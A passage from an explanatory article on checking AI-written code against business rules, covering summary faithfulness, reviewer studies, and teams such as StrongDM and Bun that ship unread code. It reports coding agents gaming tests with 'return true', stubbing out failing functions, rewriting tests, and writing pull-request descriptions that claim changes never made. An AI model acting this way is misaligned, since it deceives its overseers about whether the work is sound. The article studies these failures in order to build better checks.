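A high score also doesn't mean the summary helps a person. Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries often listed the code's steps one by one, which makes regeneration easy but saves the reader little effort. Dristi and Dwyer measure this separately by generating nine versions of the code from each summary and checking how much they differ. The versions are more alike when the summary specifies more of the code's details.

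In the refund example, the regenerated function would follow the approval rule and the original would not. The mismatch shows that the code and the summary disagree, but not which is wrong. An exact description of the faulty function would score 100%, because the model would reproduce the fault.

### How accurate agents' own descriptions are

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), Gong, Pinna and colleagues examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. They classed 1.7% of the descriptions as highly inconsistent with the code, with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Of the 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions they read, 45% claimed changes the agent hadn't made and 22% left out significant changes.

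The 1.7% came from an automatic score based on the length of the description, the kinds of file it mentioned and the type of task. In a hand-labelled sample, the score found only 55% of the clearly inconsistent descriptions, and 26% of the descriptions it flagged were false alarms. It could detect an agent that claimed to have added tests without touching a test file, but not the error in the refund summary, because that summary describes the right file and kind of change.

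*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing single commits but worse at summarising a whole pull request. A manager is more likely to read the pull request summary than the descriptions of single commits.

### Why the model wrote it that way

An agent can give a plausible reason for its code even if that reason had no effect on what it wrote. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) define an explanation's faithfulness as how well the factors it implies were influential match those that actually were. To identify the latter, they use a second AI model to change one factor in the input at a time. They then estimate how much each change affects the answer of the model being tested. In a test of social bias, some explanations hid the influence of bias on the answer. On medical questions, some made misleading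 claims about which evidence had mattered.

The shop could try this on its coding agent, which gives the policy as its reason for checking `order.approved`. It could run the agent again with a policy that explicitly requires a separate approval for each refund, and then with the original policy but without the older code that uses `order.approved`. If the check changes only when the older code is removed, the stated reason was probably wrong. Agents' output varies between runs, so the shop would have to run each version several times.

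*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the objection that common faithfulness tests measure only whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether the same internal computation produced both its answer and its explanation. *TraceCoder* (2026), which describes a system that stores an explanation with each piece of generated code, calls exposing a model's internal reasoning an open research challenge.

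Most of the shop's rules can be checked without knowing the agent's reasons. For example, whether a refund exceeds the amount paid doesn't depend on why the agent wrote the code as it did. Knowing the reason helps when the shop wants to prevent a fault from recurring. If the agent copied a faulty check from older code, the shop should correct the older code too, or the next agent may copy it again.

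### Whether explanations help people find faults

Lahiri and others have proposed that people review short specifications instead of whole programs, and plain-language explanations seem likely to help. Kaufman and colleagues tested whether they do with 86 Python programmers. Each programmer saw about ten functions, all with an AI-written assertion about the function's result, and judged whether the assertion was correct. Some assertions had no comment. Others had a plain-language comment that matched the assertion exactly, left out a condition, added one, or both left one out and added another.

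The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about the same in both cases, roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. One function returned the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Its incorrect assertion failed whenever a shared element appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed that it was wrong.

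Comments didn't improve accuracy overall, even when they matched the assertion exactly. Comments that left out a condition made people less accurate than exact comments did. They also made people more confident than no comment did (4.25 compared with 3.99).

The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the functions were small benchmark problems, so the percentages may not apply to current models or larger programs. But the result doesn't seem limited to beginners, because neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted accuracy. In a follow-up, ten more programmers described their thinking aloud. When they decided an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through a specific input that broke it. Their judgments were wrong in seven of the 12 cases where they relied on intuition.

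Other studies have found that explanations affect what people accept, without showing that people accept the right things. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), an experiment with 173 programmers, found that comments influenced how much AI-written code they adopted, whatever their expertise. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), a study with 34 participants, found that fuller explanations increased their trust in an AI reviewer, but its design couldn't show whether the explanations helped them notice bad advice.

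### How people read code labelled as AI-written

Telling reviewers that an AI model wrote the code might make them more careful. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and included a prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each of these passages carried the label for some participants and not for others.

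Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, especially when it was complex. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But the label didn't change the length of their saccades, the jumps the eye makes between the points where it pauses. Short jumps suggest close, line-by-line reading, so the researchers concluded that people had spent more time without reading more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure how many of these faults participants found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

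Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as a requirement and kept checking the code against it, while others read it first as background. Khojah and colleagues recommend storing prompts with the code's records so reviewers can consult them. This would help the shop's reviewers see what the developer asked for, but the developer may have misread the policy when writing the prompt.

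### Understanding code that someone else wrote

Using AI to write code can also leave people less able to judge it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 developers who were given two tasks in Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI help.

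According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test the skill a reviewer needs to find faults. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

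Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39%. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions about the code averaged 86%, and three who asked for code and explanations together averaged 68%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have been more likely to ask questions. The quiz tested knowledge of the library, not whether people could tell if a program obeyed a rule.

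In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis argues that working on code with AI requires a better understanding of the system than working without it. Spinellis points out that programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand will probably fail unless they first understand it, which acts as a "control gate". But when an AI-written change has already passed its automated tests, a reviewer can approve it without understanding it, and nothing will reveal the mistake. The reviewer must therefore understand the code and correctly judge how well they understand it.

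People are often poor at judging their own understanding. Spinellis cites research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as can openers and sewing machines. AI-written code makes this worse because it tends to look right even when it is faulty, and people tend to trust automated systems too much. The research Spinellis cites wasn't about code, but programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

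The argument is strongest when a reviewer's approval is the main evidence. A proof of the ceiling rule is just as good whether or not the reviewer understands the function. For other rules, the shop could recreate the gate with a prediction test. Before approving a change, the reviewer would predict what the function does with a few requests, and then run it. A reviewer who expected the function to hold the second large refund would discover the mistake when they ran it.

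### Using explanations to guide other checks

An explanation is most useful when it makes a specific claim that someone can check. The 2024 study of inaccurate comments proposed an automatic check called document testing, in which an AI model writes tests based on a comment and a program runs them on the code. The test results had a robust statistical relationship with the comments' accuracy. For the refund summary, one test might approve a 300-euro refund, request another 250 euros on the same order, and check that the function holds the payment. The test would fail, and the shop would consult the policy to decide whether to correct the summary or the function.

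An accurate explanation can also reveal that the agent misread a rule. A finance director who reads that the function compares each payment with 200 euros can object that the limit applies to the whole order, without reading any code. This could work even when every model makes the same mistake, as all six did in Councilman and colleagues' file-copying task. A sentence identifying the computer the file came from would have exposed the mistake.

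This works only if the explanation describes the code and doesn't just repeat the request. An agent that has read the policy may summarize what the function was supposed to do. AI models write better tests when they haven't seen the code, but for explanations the shop should probably use a fresh session that is given the code but not the policy, because a good explanation has to include the code's mistakes.

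Prose may not be the best format for the finance director either. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) suggests that business users may judge code more reliably from other representations than from natural language. The shop could run the function on sample requests and show the director a table of the requests and results, so the director wouldn't have to trust an AI model's description.

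Explanations and trace links also help the shop account for its decisions. If a customer disputes a refund, staff need to know which rule applied, which code applied it and who approved that code. Approval needs a named person because people may not regard AI-written code as theirs. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT considered an average of 45% of their submitted code their own, compared with 81% for students who had worked without AI.

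An explanation alone doesn't show that the code follows the policy. The explanation must match the code in every case the policy covers, and the behaviour it describes must obey the policy. The finance director can judge whether the described behaviour obeys the policy by reading the explanation. Showing that the explanation matches the code requires the same kind of evidence as checking code against any other specification. If the shop regenerates the function from its explanation and the two versions agree on thousands of randomly chosen real requests, the result has the same limits as thousands of passing tests.

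## Evidence from teams that release unread code

Most of the studies so far tested one method at a time, usually on small benchmark problems. A few teams already combine several methods and release software that nobody has read in full. Most of the evidence on the results comes from the teams themselves or from surveys by companies that sell code-checking tools.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells security software that manages who can access a company's systems. One of its teams doesn't allow people to write or review code. Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025, and calls this approach a software factory in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). People supply specifications and test scenarios, and agents write, run and revise the code. According to the team's website, StrongDM's *Factory*, people only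 state what they want and correct the system as a whole.

The team first tried ordinary tests, but the agents found shortcuts, such as writing `return true`, which passes a narrow test without doing the work. An agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite them to match faulty code. The team therefore switched to scenarios, which describe how somebody would use the software from start to finish. It often keeps these scenarios outside the codebase. A scenario for the refund function might be that a customer returns a 300-euro coat, a manager approves the refund the next day, and the customer receives the money once.

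An AI model judges the results, and StrongDM reports them as a "satisfaction" score, the share of all observed runs through all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. McCarthy says StrongDM uses a share instead of a pass or fail because much of its software itself contains AI agents, so its behaviour varies between runs.

The satisfaction score, which is the share of runs that went well, is a poor measure for a rule that the software must never break. If the refund function logged a card number in one of 3,000 runs and the other runs went well, its score would still be 99.97%. The judge might not count the leak as a failure, because the customer got the right refund. The shop would need a separate check that rejects a version after a single leak.

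Hidden scenarios can also become less useful over time. McCarthy compares them to the held-out data that researchers use to test a trained model. But in the factory, scenarios also guide the agents' work, so the agents presumably learn something from each failure. After many rounds, the code may fit those scenarios better than it fits customers' needs. A team could reserve some scenarios only for deciding whether to release the code.

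StrongDM's products connect to other companies' services, which limit how often a customer can call them. The team had agents build working copies of six of these services, including Slack and the login service Okta. StrongDM runs thousands of scenarios an hour against the copies, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in a real service. The volume matters because a small number of passing tests can't rule out a rare fault. Even at 3,000 independent runs an hour, the team would need about six weeks without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a fault affects fewer than one run in a million.

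That figure would apply only to the copies. A copy can share the code's mistakes, as the emulator did in Dubray's restaurant system. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, describes how StrongDM tried to prevent this. The agents worked from each service's public documentation, and the team required the copies to work with popular libraries that programmers use to connect to the real service. This check is useful because StrongDM's agents didn't write the libraries. However, it can't reveal differences in behaviour that the libraries never use, such as how long the real service takes to cancel a former employee's access.

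### Objections and missing results

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, visited the team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations of its coding agent, the copied services and a large group of simulated users. His account is independent, but it covers demonstrations the team invited him to see after three months' work, not customers' use of the software. He was impressed by the copies but surprised that the team chose to build security software, which he would expect to be the last thing anyone built from unreviewed AI code.

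Willison also questioned the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use has room to improve. Willison estimates that this adds about $20,000 a month per engineer, which only a very profitable product could support. Much of that money presumably pays for checking, so cheaper models would weaken his objection.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that AI models both write the software and judge it. If the models share blind spots, adding more scenarios won't fully solve the problem. This correlation problem also affects AI auditors, and StrongDM's published account doesn't measure it.

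McCarthy's account shows that a company was willing to work this way and how it did so, but it gives no figures for defects, outages or security incidents, so it doesn't show how often the resulting software fails. Delinea, another security company, has since bought StrongDM, but the sale is little evidence of how well one team's code works. Outsiders can inspect some of the factory's output because StrongDM has published it, including about 32,000 lines of code for storing AI conversations.

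### Porting Bun in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives much more detail about a project that translated an existing program. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. By Sumner's account, AI agents translated its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran on an Anthropic model that was not yet public. This is therefore a self-report from someone with an interest in the model's success, but Sumner is unusually open about what went wrong.

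Sumner wanted to prevent recurring bugs in which Bun used memory after releasing it or never released it. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, so it enforces part of the project's policy on every line without anyone reading the code. Code inside blocks marked `unsafe` is exempt from some of these checks, and about 4% of the new code was in such blocks when Sumner wrote the account.

Before translating everything, Sumner and Claude wrote a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. They tried it on three of the 1,448 files. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate sessions, so they didn't see the author's reasoning. At peak, about 64 agents ran at once.

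The agents took shortcuts here too. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, some put empty stand-ins in place of functions that had errors. Others wrote long comments defending their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. When something went wrong, Sumner generally changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

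The main evidence that the translation worked was Bun's existing test suite. The suite is written in TypeScript and tests Bun from outside, so it could run on both versions. On Linux, it had 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. At first, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all three operating systems. The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

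Sumner also read a lot of the code, comparing the two versions side by side, and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real differences. But the change added more than a million lines, and reading them all in 11 days would have meant reading over 90,000 a day, so he probably read only part of it.

Sumner reports that the agents skipped or deleted no tests. In an online discussion, Sumner added that the merge changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141. Most of the additions were new tests, but some changes were necessary because the new version used less memory. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, but the new version could read the file, so the test now uses 200,000 levels. That change is reasonable, but a careless or dishonest edit to a test could look similar. A person can read 1,453 changed lines of tests in a day, and they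 are probably the most valuable part of such a change to read.

### What Bun's tests missed

By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the translation introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

One fault involved a check that the program performs on itself. In Zig, the code inside the check always ran, and it also added a file to a list. The Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler removes from the version customers receive, so that version never added the file. The fault didn't occur in the developers' debugging version, so a team that tests only a debugging version can't find a fault like this.

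Another fault came from a temporary value an agent had left in the code. The old program stored filenames in blocks of 2,048, and the new one used blocks of 64. This lowered the maximum number of filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A reader might have noticed the problem at once, because a comment next to the number marked it as a stand-in. A test would have had to create hundreds of thousands of filenames to catch the fault.

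Nineteen faults is a small number for a program of this size, and Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs that exist in the old one. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people had used the old version for years and the new one for weeks. The 19 also include only faults that somebody had noticed and reported. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began testing Bun's file-reading code continuously on generated inputs. After 100 billion runs, the testing had led to about 15 further corrections, and a person reviewed each one.

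The new version of Bun reached real users. Sumner writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had used it since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison found a Bun version number that hadn't yet appeared in a public release in an installed copy of Claude Code. This supports the claim that Claude Code was using the new version, but doesn't show how well it performed.

### Rebuilding Copilot in small steps

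GitHub gradually replaced the software that runs its Copilot agent with 800,000 lines of Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) is the company's own account of the project. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), drawing on that account, reports that the work took about three and a half months, $120,000 in AI use and three weeks of Stephen Toub's own time. Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

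The team moved one component per pull request and released 135 versions along the way. The old and new components ran together, so if a release failed, the engineers could look first at the component they had just replaced. With Bun, the whole program changed at once, so any part could have caused a new fault.

According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the project used automated tests and human review across 128 pull requests. These averaged more than 6,000 lines of new code each, far too much for a reviewer to follow closely. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that no human read all 800,000 lines, although Toub's teammates reviewed the work. Jovanović also corrects the popular story that one engineer and a team of agents did everything. The project is evidence about code that experts read in part,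 and a team without such reviewers might get a worse result.

### What an old program can and can't confirm

A rewrite of an existing program is easier to check because developers can run both versions on almost any input and compare the outputs, which is called differential testing. As Engineer's Codex points out, the old application serves as the specification for the rewrite.

Teams differ in how strictly they compare the new code with the old program. The strictest comparison was in a smaller project that Willison quotes, in which a developer used AI agents to translate 25,000 lines of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust in two weeks. The developer required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output and reported no regressions. This was possible because the code turns text into instructions for a computer, so everything it does appears in its output. Bun's developers relied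 instead on tests, which cover only the results somebody thought to check.

Wang and Sengupta (2026), who work at the bank JPMorgan Chase, used a much looser comparison in *From Translation to Superset*. They had an AI model translate a coding agent from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and used public benchmarks for coding agents to guide the revisions. These benchmarks measure how many tasks each version completes, but two versions could get the same score while following different rules. For example, only one might ask for permission before deleting a file.

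Checking the new program against the old one also preserves the old one's rule violations, such as any loophole for split refunds. Bun's old code similarly contained an error that could make it write just past the end of a block of memory, and the agents copied it. The new version used smaller blocks, which made the error much easier to trigger. The error came to light because Rust stopped the program instead of letting it overwrite other memory.

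The old program may also do things that nobody wrote down or tested. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss this hidden behaviour. For example, Bun's users depended on its high limit of 8.4 million filenames without knowing that the limit existed.

A new feature has no old behaviour to compare against. If the shop starts paying refunds as store credit, the team can't tell from the old function whether the ceiling rule should apply to the credit, the cash or their total. The team needs either scenarios like StrongDM's or a specification, which secunet's supervisor also needed when agents wrote the company's encryption software in Ada/SPARK.

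OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a large project of this kind, in which three engineers began with no human-written code and directed the Codex agent for five months. The project produced about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. The pull requests averaged nearly 700 lines, so each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day to keep up, while also directing the agents. These figures show how fast a small team can produce software without a reference program, but they don't measure how often the software broke its rules.

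### What surveys and project records add

Surveys cover many more organisations, but they record what people believe or remember. Kerner reported on a November 2026 poll, sponsored by the AI review company CodeRabbit, in which only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Nearly half (47%) said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code the same agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently.

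These answers suggest that many companies are moving towards releasing unread code without having planned to. StrongDM decided not to review code and built other checks instead. A company whose reviewers approve changes they only partly understand may have neither proper review nor other checks.

LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports similar results from an earlier survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking software. In that survey, 96% didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. Some of the others may rely on a colleague or an automatic scan to check it later, so the survey doesn't show that half of all AI-written code goes unchecked.

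Other teams respond to the same doubts by holding code back. LeadDev reported that in a survey of 309 engineering leaders and practitioners by Flux, another vendor, 35% of teams used AI to write code but wouldn't release it because they weren't confident they could do so safely. Surveys of what goes wrong with released AI code therefore leave out some of the most cautious teams.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report in which four in five organisations said that AI-written code had caused them an outage. This figure counts organisations with at least one outage, so it doesn't measure the risk from each change. For example, if one in 6,200 AI-written changes causes an outage, a company that releases 10,000 of them a year has about an 80% chance of at least one outage that year. To judge the risk from each change, the shop would need the number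 of outages per thousand AI-written changes, and the same figure for code that people wrote and reviewed.

Engineers who release code without reading it still have to understand it when something fails. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools. The survey found that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. This finding benefits Undo, but it also fits Shen and Tamkin's trial, in which the AI group fell furthest behind on debugging questions.

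Project records don't rely on people's memory. Microsoft published GitHub data on 3,960 pull requests, 878 from the Copilot coding agent and the rest from its own developers. The agent's success rate was 67.9%, compared with 87.1% for the developers. If nobody had looked at the agent's changes, some of the unsuccessful third might have reached users unless an automatic check stopped them.

The difference of 19 percentage points doesn't measure the agent's quality. Microsoft stresses that its developers chose the agent's tasks, which were usually narrower than the ones people take on, so the two groups of changes were selected differently. A developer may also try an idea with an agent and abandon it with little lost work. People still rejected many agent-written changes, but a team deciding whether to stop reviewing would need to know why, and how many of those changes its tests would have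 caught.

### Who is responsible for unread code

Courts and customers may still expect a person to answer for the software. The Stanford article argues that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work. If an access-control system fails because of a fault no human saw, the responsible party might be the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the AI model, or the company that sold the product. The article adds that people who stop reading code may lose the skills to find out why it failed.

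Responsibility to the customer is often easier to settle. A shop that owes a customer 80 euros owes it whether a person or an agent wrote the refund function. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for injury or property damage from a defect even if nobody proves that it was careless. Skipping review doesn't remove that liability. The directive wouldn't cover a refund that was too small, and it leaves the manufacturer and its AI supplier to settle who bears the cost.

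The article's points about disclosure and contracts are harder to answer. A vendor could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software, that other agents tested it on copies of the customer's services, and that the software's satisfaction score was high enough. The customer would have no accepted standard for judging that score. The vendor's contract probably contains the same disclaimers that software companies used when people reviewed the code. The article suggests that a confident vendor could offer a warranty based on its scenarios and scores, but notes that no vendor has done so and that insurers have no category for such software.

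### What industry standards require

The Stanford article also claims that no regulatory framework addresses this way of making software. Few rules mention coding agents by name, but several industries have standards for checking code, and these allow considerable use of automated evidence.

The shop handles card numbers, so its contracts with banks and card companies require it to follow PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, requires a company to review custom software for security flaws before release, but the review can be manual, automated or both. If the review is manual, the reviewer must know how to review code and write it securely, must not be the code's author, and must have management approve the result. For either kind of review, the company must test each change to the live system and have an authorised person approve it. The shop could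 therefore release a refund function that nobody had read, as long as the function had passed an automated review and testing and an authorised person had approved its release.

Aviation requires more evidence. Authorities accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard, as a way to show that aircraft software is safe. It requires evidence that the source code meets detailed written requirements and that each part of the code traces back to them. For the most critical software, much of the checking must be done by a tool or by someone other than the developer. A team that relies on a tool without checking its output may first have to qualify the tool, which means showing that it does its job reliably. A supplement to the standard also lets teams use formal proof for some of the evidence. A small proof checker seems much easier to qualify than an AI auditor whose answer may change between runs.

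IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, as amended in 2015, requires manufacturers to verify each software unit in the two higher safety classes and record the results. Manufacturers can choose the method, but if they rely on tests, they must also evaluate the test procedures. A company that let an agent write both the code and its tests would still have to show that the tests were good enough.
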